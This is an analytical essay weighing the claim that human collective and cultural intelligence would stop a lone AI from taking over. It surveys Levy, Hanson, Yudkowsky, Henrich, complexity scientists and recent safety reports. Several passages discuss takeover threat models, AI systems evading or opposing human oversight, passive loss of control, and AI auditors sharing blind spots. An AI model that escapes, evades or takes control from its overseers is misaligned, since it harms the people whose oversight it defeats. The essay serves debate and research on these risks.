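# Collective and Cultural Intelligence as an Argument Against Takeover by a Single AI

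## The argument and the terms it uses

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a single system could become so much cleverer than people that it would take control of the world. The argument from collective and cultural intelligence responds to this worry. Its defenders include anthropologists, philosophers and complexity scientists (who study how large-scale order arises from many interacting parts). They hold that humans rule the planet because of what they share and store, such as languages, recipes, laws, libraries and markets, rather than because each human is clever. If they are right, it is unclear what a single machine would gain from being very clever.

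The worry that a single AI could take over often rests on a comparison with gorillas. Humans are cleverer than gorillas, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that human fate might come to depend in the same way on a machine cleverer than humans. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), attributes the human advantage to culture instead. He thinks a human brain on its own is not a much better problem-solver than a gorilla's, and that a machine with nothing but a better brain would lack human culture just as gorillas do.

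### Terms for human power

*Collective intelligence* is the ability of a group to solve problems, which can exceed that of any member. Science is the usual example. A researcher who favours one hypothesis looks for evidence for it and is slow to see its faults, while a rival who favours another sees those faults at once. Levy argues that this lets a field reach the truth even though none of its members is especially good at doing so. Both sides of the argument accept that groups matter, since Bostrom also uses the term and, according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), his *Superintelligence* compares the machine with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity as well as with one person.

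*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that build up over generations until no one could reinvent them alone. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, gave the example of bitter cassava, a root crop that contains cyanide, in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. A quick rinse improves the taste but leaves enough poison to build up in the body over time. Peoples in South America developed a long sequence of steps that removes the danger. When the crop reached Africa, people there fell ill from eating badly processed cassava.

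Researchers often use the term more loosely. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, require only that somebody changes a behaviour, that others learn the change, that it improves performance, and that the cycle repeats. Homing pigeons meet these criteria. In one experiment a lone bird learned a route home and then flew it with a novice, and the experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird of each pair with a new one. After five generations the routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown without newcomers. The argument about AI needs a richer kind of accumulation, in which techniques depend on one another, branch into separate lines and recombine. Only humans have so far shown this kind.

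An *artifact* is a made thing that stores knowledge or does part of the thinking, such as writing, a number system or software. A walker with a map can cross a mountain range without learning what the surveyors learned in years of charting it. An *institution* is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules that coordinates many people. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) observe in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are defined roles, whoever fills them. They also describe a scribe in ancient Sumer who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. That role depended on both the clay records, which were artifacts, and the system of scribes and stores, which was an institution.

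### Terms for machines

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, rewrites it in another language, runs the tests and repairs whatever fails. A *lone AI* is a single AI system that acts without a society of its own and against the rest of civilization. In the usual story, it escapes from a laboratory and plots against everyone. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) adopts Bostrom's definition of a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A singleton is one possible outcome of the contest between a lone AI and the rest of civilization, and it need not involve AI, since a human world government would also be one.

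An *AI population* is many AI instances, whether copies of one model or different models, that run at once and can divide work and share results. A thousand copies of one model, each testing a different drug compound and pooling its findings, would be a small one. The border between a lone AI and an AI population is hard to draw. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that one superintelligent system may consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Anyone who argues that "one AI" could not beat civilization therefore has to say what counts as one. If a shared owner or a shared goal is enough, a lone AI can have a workforce as large as a country's. The argument works only against an AI that is alone in a stricter sense, with no other minds to specialize, disagree with it and catch its mistakes.

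*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, but definitions differ on whose ability it must exceed. Some use individual experts. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The definition affects what a defender of the argument can deny. If superintelligence means "better than any person", it is an open question whether such a system could beat a large firm, let alone a civilization. If it means "better than a large firm", any system that qualifies has already made up for much of what it lacked. The defender then has to hold that no lone system will ever qualify, or that the gap between one firm and eight billion people is still decisive.

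An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. For example, a model finds a better way to train models, and its successor finds an even better one. This does not require a single mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its forecast on the combined cognitive labour of all AI systems, which it estimates was growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour.

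*Takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against its will, as when the systems that run a country's power grid and weapons defeat every attempt to switch them off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a dictator who rules through obedient AI as a separate danger.

### Three premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Human power comes mainly from accumulated culture and social organization.
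2. What a lone AI gains by being smarter is individual ability.
3. Individual ability, however great, cannot make up for the lack of a society.

Therefore a lone AI would not outcompete civilization.

A recent statement of the view is *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), by the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger of the University of Western Australia. They describe human intelligence as "social, embodied and collective". No scientist works alone, they write, and language itself is a joint achievement thousands of years old, whereas AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. They call it a "category error" to compare the two as if they competed on the same terms, and describe the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence as "more hype than insight".

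The article contains premises 1 and 2. It does not contain premise 3, or at least gives no reason for it, since a system could be a different kind of thing from a society and still defeat one. The remark about isolation was also out of date when it appeared in February 2026. A month later, Evans and colleagues described agents that split into copies, give each copy a subtask and recombine the results.

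Of the three premises, premise 1 has the most evidence. Henrich defends it in *The Secret of Our Success*, which attributes human success to "collective brains" and not to innate intelligence. Among those who doubt it are evolutionary psychologists who, according to Mesoudi and Thornton, trace complex behaviour to genes and individual cognition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) presents a subtler rival view, that human cognition depends centrally on the brain, even when people work in groups and use technology, and that the brain has tight limits on cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory. This view is compatible with everything Henrich says about cassava. Culture may explain why people today can do so much more than people 100,000 years ago, whose brains were much the same, and brains may explain why gorillas never built up a similar culture.

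Three kinds of evidence bear on premise 1. History and archaeology show what happened to societies that gained or lost contact with others. Experiments compare groups with individuals directly, though on small tasks over short periods. Mathematical models estimate how much knowledge a population of a given size could sustain under certain assumptions about learning. In all three, mostly the society varies and the brain stays the same, but for AI we also want to know what happens when the brain changes.

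Premise 2 is less obvious for modern AI systems than it first looks. Developers train language models on an enormous stock of human writing, so even a solitary model begins with a large share of what culture has stored. Levy anticipated this in 2016, granting that an AI could learn the contents of culture from digitized books and journals, with the possible exception of know-how that no text captures. Levy's answer was that the world keeps changing, so a machine would also need culture's further growth. That is reasonable, but it narrows the premise, because a lone AI is then like a scholar with a complete library and no colleagues. Experiments with AI agents, and records of what agents have done at work, show how much an AI can do alone and how much it gains from working with others.

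The whole argument then depends on premise 3. Levy acknowledges that a machine might beat a cultural species without having a culture, just as humans outcompete birds without learning to fly. An argument that some limits on a single mind cannot be overcome with more computing power could fill this gap, and Levy offers one. Endlessly many things might bear on a decision, even a choice of restaurant, so a faster thinker still needs shortcuts, and biases that mislead one reasoner can help a group whose members have different biases. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes a related claim from law and economics, that even an intelligence described in the singular requires institutions and the transmission of knowledge between people.

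Bakshi also concedes that human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone can study. This weakens premise 3 more than the other two, because premise 3 includes the words "however great" and nobody has observed a mind far above the human level and without a society. Explorers who starved where local people thrived show what happens to human minds cut off from the right culture, but extending that lesson to all minds is a theoretical step. Models that raise individual ability as well as population size can help test the premise, as can contests between one strong AI system and a team of weaker ones, though only within the range of ability that such tests reach.

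### Three conclusions

Readers who accept this argument may still draw different conclusions from it. The mildest, a claim about how AI ability grows, is that no single system will rise suddenly. Evans and colleagues defend it most clearly, calling the picture of a single titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong. They still expect billions of people and eventually trillions of agents to produce something radically more powerful than today's intelligence.

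The conclusion the three premises support is that no lone system will take over, which is a claim about who wins a contest. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) argues that since no single agent can acquire knowledge without social interaction, the danger from a singleton "should not be of serious concern". This inference is too quick, because an AI that reads what people write and talks with millions of them has plenty of social interaction, and could turn on them afterwards.

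Neither of these conclusions implies the other. Machines might become far more intelligent than people within a few years and still not control humanity's fate, which is the possibility Levy defends. Or many systems might improve slowly together until one pulls ahead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe, describes that path, in which small differences between rival systems compound through computing power and self-improvement, and one may eventually dominate the rest.

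The strongest conclusion, that there will be no AI takeover at all, does not follow from the failure of a lone AI. The premises explain why an AI without a society would lose, but leave open how an AI with one would fare. Ruling out every takeover requires the further premise that AI systems cannot form a real society. Levy rejects this premise, seeing no obstacle in principle to machines developing cumulative culture. Levy instead hopes that AI systems would value human diversity and so have a reason to keep people flourishing.

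Premise 1 can even make the danger look worse, because if shared knowledge and organization decide who wins, the rival to fear is whoever shares and organizes best. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the same point as Henrich, that collective intelligence made humans the dominant species, and argues that AI systems could form better collectives, since people have trouble acting in very large groups and fall into groupthink. When Patel put a version of this argument to Henrich, asking about AI systems that copy everything they know and communicate without words, Henrich agreed that they had great potential to expand the collective brain. Henrich's doubts were about sameness, since many human innovations began as copying errors or chance meetings, and a population of near-identical minds that copy perfectly might have too few of either. Experiments with groups of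 agents can test this.

Takeover also need not look like a contest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as "one or more" systems operating outside anyone's control, so a lone AI is only one case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure. Passive loss of control can happen without any AI outwitting civilization. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), it happens through a series of small decisions, each sensible because it saves time or money, until stopping the systems would cut off people's livelihoods.

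Whether such a drift counts as a takeover depends on the words "against its will". People who hand over decisions and remain content have lost control without a takeover. The drift becomes a takeover when they want the decisions back and cannot get them. Evidence on this point comes from agents already working inside organizations and from written scenarios. A scenario can show that a path is coherent without showing how likely it is.

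## Complexity scientists on institutions and artifacts as thinking systems

According to Premise 1, human power lies in society, but a society has no brain. If the premise is right, people, rules and objects together must be able to work out things that none of the people could alone. Economists and complexity scientists have explained how this can happen in enough detail that we can ask whether a machine could do without such a system.

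### How an institution uses knowledge that no member has

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who became one of the founders of AI, held that human rationality is *bounded*. The world is too complicated for any person to take in, so people settle for a solution that is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi build on this idea in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. As they read Simon, large institutions exist because people are limited in this way. An institution lets many people divide a problem into pieces small enough for each to handle.

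In January 1956, Simon and Allen Newell had a program that could prove theorems in logic but no computer to run it on, because theirs was on back order. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi 2025) quotes Simon's account of how they ran it with people instead. They wrote the program's rules on index cards and gave one each to Simon's wife, their three children (one of whom was nine) and some graduate students. Each person carried out one rule, or recited one piece of the program's memory, when the person a level above asked for it, and the group proved the theorems.

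Newell and Simon understood the whole scheme because they had written the cards, but a market has no such author. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate even though nobody sees the whole economy. An invented example shows how this could work.

Suppose the world uses 100 tonnes of copper a day at $10,000 a tonne, and a flood closes a mine that produced ten of those tonnes. Buyers now want more copper than there is, so sellers can charge more. When the price reaches $11,000, a pipe maker finds plastic cheaper and buys six tonnes less. At $11,500, a saucepan maker switches to aluminium and buys three tonnes less. At $11,800, a scrap dealer finds it profitable to strip wire from derelict buildings, which supplies the last tonne. Supply now matches demand and the price stops rising. A cable maker, who has no substitute and would have paid $20,000, buys as much as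 before.

Each of them used knowledge that the others lacked. The pipe maker knew about plastic and the scrap dealer knew about the buildings, and neither needed to know about the flood. Nobody had a full list of the prices at which each firm would change its behavior. A planner who wanted to ration copper equally well would have had to collect that list, which is hard because a firm may not know its own limit until it has to choose. The result was still good, since the substitutes and the scrap cost $12,300 a day more than the lost copper did, whereas the cable maker would have lost $100,000 a day by giving up ten tonnes. Plastic producers then saw orders rise and raised their own prices, and a toy maker who had never bought any copper started to make thinner toys without knowing that there had been a flood.

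Farrell and Shalizi describe prices as one example of a *coarse-graining*, a simplified summary that makes a complex reality manageable. Macaques create a simple one by exchanging signals of submission, which give the troop a rough shared ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. This works in a group whose members all know each other, but millions of strangers need impersonal summaries, such as prices, census categories and official statistics.

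Every summary leaves out information. The price of copper would have risen in the same way whether the mine was going to reopen in a week or never, so a pipe maker who built a plastics factory in response might regret it. The omissions can also favour one side. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat and corn into a few broad grades so buyers did not have to inspect every load. Elevator owners, who bought and stored farmers' grain, learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for the better grade. Farmers believed that somebody was robbing them but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

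This account gives premise 1 a mechanism, but it supports premise 3 less than it first seems to. However fast a lone AI thought, it would not know the options that only the pipe maker knows, but it would not need to redo the market's work, because prices are public. An AI with a bank account could look up the price of copper and profit from everyone else's adjustments, as any trader can. To rule that out, a defender needs some reason why people would notice the AI and shut it out. Hayek's theory does not provide one, because traders in an anonymous market do not need to know whom they are dealing with.

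### Krakauer on tools that teach and tools that replace

In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (Nautilus, 2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, dates the beginnings of artificial intelligence to long before computers. Sailors carried the astrolabe, an instrument for finding stars and planets, in place of a library, a set of charts and a mathematician. It combined memory, search and calculation, and Krakauer finds the same combination in phone apps.

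Krakauer calls some artifacts *complementary*. People who become expert with an abacus can eventually put it away and calculate with a mental image of it, and expert slide rule users can do something similar. *Competitive* artifacts, such as calculators and satellite navigation, make people more capable while in use but leave them no better off than before once they are taken away. A commentary on the website of the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, explains that a calculator runs its algorithm out of sight, so the user has nothing to internalize.

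Krakauer suspects that competitive artifacts can also leave people less able than before, since someone who relies on a navigation app has no reason to maintain a sense of direction. His essay includes no measurements of this. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) classifies tools more finely, by whether they enhance human cognitive labour, displace it harmfully, or replace it with neutral effect. The philosopher Andy Clark is more relaxed still, and in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) he treats building hybrid thinking systems as basic human nature.

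Because of this distinction, Krakauer worries about an "aggressive App" that wears away judgment, rather than about HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*. Krakauer compares the app's users to Homer's lotus eaters, who were too content to want to go home. This is close to passive loss of control. It may well be the more likely danger, but that is no evidence against the danger of an AI like HAL.

Krakauer's direct comments on existential risk come from the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, in an episode recorded when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. He complained that the debate lacked discipline and ignored precedent. Biologists met at Asilomar soon after the invention of recombinant DNA and imposed a moratorium on themselves. Governments agreed treaties on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. In the United States, deaths per mile driven have fallen by about 95 per cent in a century, thanks to traffic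 lights, seat belts and driving tests. Krakauer concluded that small rules that hardly anybody objects to can prevent most of the harm, and that drastic proposals about AI have no such record.

Jim Rutt, the host, answered that AI moves much faster and costs much less. He put the price of the first atomic bomb at about $300 billion in today's money and the cost of adapting a small language model at about $1,000. A more serious problem is that the precedents come from dangers that people survived. Traffic rules, for example, were written because many people had died. Learning that way requires early mistakes to be survivable, and whether they would be with AI is the point in dispute. An AI might also try to get around the rules, which a car cannot do.

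In the same conversation, Krakauer doubted that a model that uses a calculator for arithmetic should be called a general intelligence, arguing that, unlike people, it cannot internalize its tools. This is in tension with premise 1, because if human power lies largely in what people keep outside their heads, a machine that relies on outside tools is doing what humans did.

A decade after the first essay, Christopher Kempes and Krakauer considered the possibility that machines will soon solve practical problems faster than any scientist. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), they imagine aliens who land on Earth already knowing everything that scientists hope to discover. People would still have to learn to talk to them, spend perhaps generations learning what the aliens knew, and argue about where that knowledge differed from their own. Kempes and Krakauer cite chess as evidence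 that people can keep pursuing an activity after machines surpass them. In 2017, the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in nine hours to a level that no human will match, and Chess.com has since passed 150 million members. A fast car could cover a marathon in about twelve minutes, but people still admire Sebastian Sawe for running one in 1:59:30.

Kempes and Krakauer think that science, like these pursuits, has a purpose beyond useful results, namely understanding. Walker, a physicist with ties to the same institute, warns in *The Death Of The Scientist* against the belief, which Walker finds in every age, that we finally understand reality at its most fundamental level. These arguments are a reasonable answer to scientists who fear for their vocation, but they have little bearing on takeover. Chess survived its engines partly because no engine competes with chess players for anything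 they need, and the story about the aliens assumes that the aliens are willing to teach.

### Large models as cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) applies the vocabulary of prices and bureaucracies to AI. The *Science* article is by Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and James Evans, who later wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that a large model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is best understood as a way for people to use what others have written. It is a cultural technology, like writing and print, because it changes how ideas pass from one person to another. It is also a social technology, like a market, because it turns an unmanageable mass of information into a summary that people can act on. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly using the letters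 of thousands of earlier applicants, which were in the training data.

The authors conclude that thinking of these models as intelligent agents is a mistake. By their account, agents perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and design new goals. A language model estimates which words are likely to follow which. A bigger model estimates better, but they think size alone will never make it an agent. They grant that some future artificial system could have the missing abilities, since human brains have them. Shalizi is blunter, and denies that language models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does. Prompting a model to be an agent produces the kind of text that tends to follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks fearing that such a thing will run wild makes about as much sense as having a nightmare about feral library catalogues.

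It is hard to dispute that large models are cultural technologies, but it doesn't follow that they aren't agents, because a thing can be both. Farrell and Shalizi count bureaucracy as a social technology, yet a tax office traces debtors who move house and changes its methods when they hide their money. They would reply that a bureaucracy has no intentions of its own, which may be true, but the tax office still collects the debts.

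The step looks weaker now that developers deploy models as agents. A language model on its own returns some text and stops. To make an agent, a developer adds software that runs the model's output as a command, appends the result to the text, and prompts the model for the next command. A coding agent built this way keeps editing until the tests pass. By Shalizi's thermostat standard, it has a goal, because it has a target, a measure of how far off it is, and a way to get closer. Shalizi can fairly answer that each output is still a sample from a probability distribution. But people have goals even though their neurons can be described in equally deflating terms.

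The picture of a model as a sampler of existing text fits a model that has only learned to imitate, but developers then reward models for completing tasks or giving answers that people rate highly, which moves the models away from their sources. Shalizi notes in passing that training can aim at a different distribution from that of the original text, and thinks the possibilities are huge. A year after the *Science* article, Evans's emphasis had shifted to agents that copy themselves, and Evans and colleagues mention OpenClaw, an open-source platform for building agents that persist on a user's computer.

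The other authors have kept to their position. Gopnik's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (July 2026) still argues that AI lacks abilities that children have. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". Their objection rests mostly on "self-motivated", and there they have a point, since today's agents mostly take their tasks from people. But an agent can do damage while pursuing a goal that people gave it, and takeover concerns who ends up in control, wherever the motive came from.

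If the four authors are right about what models are, premise 2 survives only in its narrower form, because a lone AI would start with a summary of recorded culture. The defender can still reply that this summary is incomplete, since statistical models do worse on rare or new cases than on common ones, and eight billion people constantly run into new cases. Farrell and Shalizi cite research on officials who use an odd case to rethink a rule that an algorithm would simply apply. How much this protects civilization depends on how well an AI can learn from what it encounters after training.

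### The next leap as a society

Evans and colleagues draw on these ideas to predict that AI will create new social units, as each earlier leap in intelligence did. In their history, those leaps owed little to better individual hardware. Primate intelligence grew with group size more than with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored social intelligence in institutions that outlast their members. With AI, they expect one person to direct many agents in some settings, one AI to serve many people in others, and these combinations to change several times a day. Even a single reasoning model seems to them to contain a "society of thought", since its reasoning often reads like a debate. A Santa Fe Institute working group has been exploring a related idea from biology, symbiogenesis, in which several organisms combine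 into a new form of life.

The primate example does not quite fit the pattern. It comes from research by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar that links the size of a species' social group to the size of its neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. So individual brains did improve, even if social life was the reason. Later leaps, from writing onwards, changed only society, so they cannot show what would happen if individuals changed too. Evans and colleagues make a good case that AI will be social, but a few past cases are not enough to support their dismissal of the single great mind as "almost certainly wrong".

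Evans and colleagues apply the same premises to *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A common method today is to have human raters score a model's answers and then train the model towards higher scores. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They suggest relying on roles and rules, as a court does. For example, a labour ministry's AI might audit a company's hiring software for bias, and an AI in the judiciary might check whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They cite the US founders' use of power to check power.

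This proposal is attractive, and something like it will probably be necessary. But it relies heavily on qualities of the people who fill the roles in a human court. A judge has a reputation to lose, colleagues who would notice a bribe, and a life outside the courtroom. If the auditing system and the system it audits are copies of one model, or had similar training, they may share the blind spot that the audit is supposed to find. Checks and balances require parties that differ, so the proposal has to build in that difference.

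Petter Holme, a network scientist and an admirer of Evans's work, objected within weeks. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme points out that groups also have ways of becoming more stupid, and suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now balance. In this story, an earlier surplus of collective intelligence brought humanity to its present knowledge, people fed that knowledge to AI, and neither people nor agents will get much further. Holme cites the diminishing returns to effort in academic science as evidence that collective intelligence does not scale. Holme admits that nobody knows whether the story is true, and would prefer both sides to stop arguing from analogies with human society.

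Collective stupidity is real, and coarse-graining explains one form of it. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities, who saw only the statistics, took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and colleagues give a milder case, in which central banks watched a few key variables, paid little attention to housing, and did not see the 2008 financial crisis coming. In both cases, the summary that made coordination possible also hid the problem from the people with the power to act.

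The diminishing returns in science are weaker evidence, because researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, so that each new one takes more work however well they cooperate. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, recalls that this view was widespread only a few years ago, and argues that AI can now do things which human researchers cannot do "even in groups". If so, Holme's wall was a limit on human groups, not on agents in general, which weakens the case for relying on premise 1 for safety.

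### Corporations and the word "superintelligence"

The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* describes a November 2025 talk at Harvard by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that no human can do alone. His example was *kaizen*, the practice in Japanese factories after the Second World War of giving line workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process. No worker could learn everything about making a car, but with the right information, workers could improve their own step in ways that helped the rest of the process.

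If a superintelligence is anything that can do more than any one person, Weyl is right, and markets would qualify too. Some people find this reassuring, since humanity has lived with corporations for centuries and has not lost control to one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A large company beats any individual at work that divides into parts, such as designing an airliner. But adding people does not speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, so a company has no advantage in speed over its own staff. Its best thinking is also not far above that of its best thinkers. A superintelligent AI might exceed people in both speed and quality of thought.

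Chess illustrates the limit on the quality of a group's thinking. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet, with advice from strong young players. A bigger team probably wouldn't close the gap to AlphaZero. A group can check its members' mistakes and pool what they notice, but it can't choose a move that none of them has seen.

It is less clear how closely chess resembles a contest for control of the world. Both chess players see the whole board, whereas nobody else could see the pipe maker's options. Unlike choosing a chess move, most of the work of running an economy or an army can be divided into parts. Under these conditions a civilization has the advantage of scale, and Yudkowsky's point about quality does not settle who would win. The point about speed is harder to answer. Prices can respond to a flood within minutes,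 but lawmakers may take years to respond to a new danger. Institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, which came to restrain earlier social technologies, took long campaigns to establish.

Corporations also differ from AI systems in that they consist of people, who can refuse an order, go to the newspapers or resign, and who have to live in whatever world the company makes. Weyl told the Harvard audience that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

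## Arguments that a lone AI could not win, and the direct replies

Hayek and the complexity scientists explain how a society can know more than any of its members. The economist Robin Hanson used similar reasoning to argue that no single machine could overtake the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" was their nickname for an intelligence explosion. In the version Hanson attacked, one AI goes from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week.

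### Hanson on one project against the world economy

Hanson explained the failure of Douglas Engelbart's computer tools project by arguing that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. Engelbart saw early that computer tools could help people improve computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson compared the project to an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks for investment to build better tools with its own tools, repeat the process, and keep all the tools secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan would work, but Engelbart's team had come close to trying it in the 1960s.

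Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about AI. A computer mouse saves an engineer some time, but the engineer still has the same brain when designing the next mouse. Writing and science had the same limit, because they changed what people knew but not their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would get better at making improvements every time it made one.

Hanson replied that an AI would have to become perhaps twenty orders of magnitude more capable, which is more than sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to world-conquering. Doing so in one week would require a doubling every two and a half hours, while the world economy takes about fifteen years to double. Yudkowsky responded that the early stages might last some years, and that a final climb of two years would support his argument just as well. Spread evenly over two years, Hanson's total would still require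 a doubling every eleven days.

In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined. If better software helps to write better software, Hanson argued, it does so outside the project too. A project that keeps its improvements secret also has nothing to sell, and so has less money to grow. Hanson also saw no single part to improve, because "intelligence" is just a name for doing many mental tasks well, which takes thousands of good components. Hanson compared the fear of one superintelligence to the mistake of someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and involves iron and coal, and pictures a blacksmith who forges an industry and threatens the town with it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that insects' intelligence likewise lies largely in doing many small things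 reliably in complicated surroundings.

This is a good argument against a secret project in a basement. It is weaker against a big AI company, which can rent out a model while keeping its design secret, and so have both the revenue and the lead. The part about components looks weaker now than in 2014, when Hanson thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities. Language models learned to translate, write programs and answer legal questions through one general method, and improving that method can improve all of these abilities together.

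Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what an AI would have to be taught. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need little data, and thought that AIs of different designs would have trouble sharing what they had learned. Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and a clever architecture. Each was partly right. Language models did need enormous quantities of the human heritage, but their developers supplied it largely as raw text, which worked far better than Hanson had expected.

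Yudkowsky's most relevant reply to Hanson is that a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them and talk to one another are not equal to one scientist who has read them all and can connect them by ordinary association. He argues that speech is slow and that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human. He also says that our ancestors' brains grew fivefold in about five million years, whereas an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. If he is right, premise 3 is doubtful, because a large enough mind would get some of the benefits of a society without the slow communication between members. It would still lack unpublished information, and his reply includes no measurement of how a mind's ability grows with its size.

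Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen more reasons from Hanson's book about a future economy of emulated human brains. One applies to the comparison between humans and other apes. If humans won by sharing culture, they may have crossed a threshold where a slightly better brain let them keep more knowledge than they lost, so knowledge accumulated. A second slight improvement would not produce another leap of that kind.

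In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson put the chance of the lone-AI story at "much less than one percent". The story needs a technology that arrives in one big jump, improves abilities across the board, and stays secret within one project for a long time. Each is rare, and Hanson reasoned that all three together are much rarer. That holds if the three are roughly independent, but they may not be, since the ability to do research in every field would make an AI both a big jump and an improvement across the board.

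Even if Hanson is right about all of this, his conclusion is about speed and the number of winners. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson still expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, with rulers who are unlikely to be much like us.

### Levy and the Martian model

The philosopher Levy challenges the intuition that makes a takeover seem obvious. Levy attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker the view that our species succeeded because each of us has a general intelligence that can solve new problems. Levy calls this the "Martian model", after the film *The Martian*, in which an astronaut stranded alone on Mars survives by solving one scientific problem after another. Anyone who holds this view will naturally expect a cleverer machine to do to us what we did to other animals.

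Levy thinks the model is false. Well-equipped explorers died in places where local people lived comfortably on inherited know-how. Human mastery of the environment has also grown enormously in the last 50,000 years, while intelligence has probably changed much less since our species appeared about 200,000 years ago.

Levy therefore expected machines far more intelligent than people within this century, but thought it might take much longer for them to control our fate. The Martian model is false, but that does not prove that a clever machine would lose, and Levy looks hard for ways it could win without a culture.

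A machine might win because it lacks our mental flaws. Levy agrees that engineers could design machines without some of these flaws, but suspects that others, such as a researcher's attachment to a pet theory, help groups reason well. Even if so, that is no reason to build the bias into a solitary machine, which could in any case assign one part of its reasoning to defend a theory and another to attack it.

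The other possibility concerns the world instead of the mind. Levy uses a result from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution. In a very stable environment, genes can encode the solutions, so creatures have little need to learn from one another. In a very unstable one, copying is useless because what worked for your parents no longer works. Imitation is useful when the environment changes at a rate between these extremes. So if machines could somehow stop the world from changing, they would surpass human culture by reading everything it had stored and adding their greater intelligence, since culture would have nothing new to discover.

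Levy thinks the world is very unlikely to stop changing. AI would speed up change, and a machine could stop it only if it already had the power that stopping it was supposed to provide. If the world keeps changing, a machine that had read every medical journal up to the day a new virus appeared would still depend on what doctors noticed in the following weeks.

The machine can read those reports too, and sooner than most doctors. In the endnotes, Levy considers AIs that are more intelligent than people and also keep up with everything people invent. Levy grants that such AIs would surpass us, and replies only that they would need us as the source of the inventions. The result about imitation can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI speeds up change enough, the world may reach the unstable range, where new invention beats copying and a fast thinker has the advantage. Levy answers that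 the internet helps people copy faster, but it helps machines at least as much.

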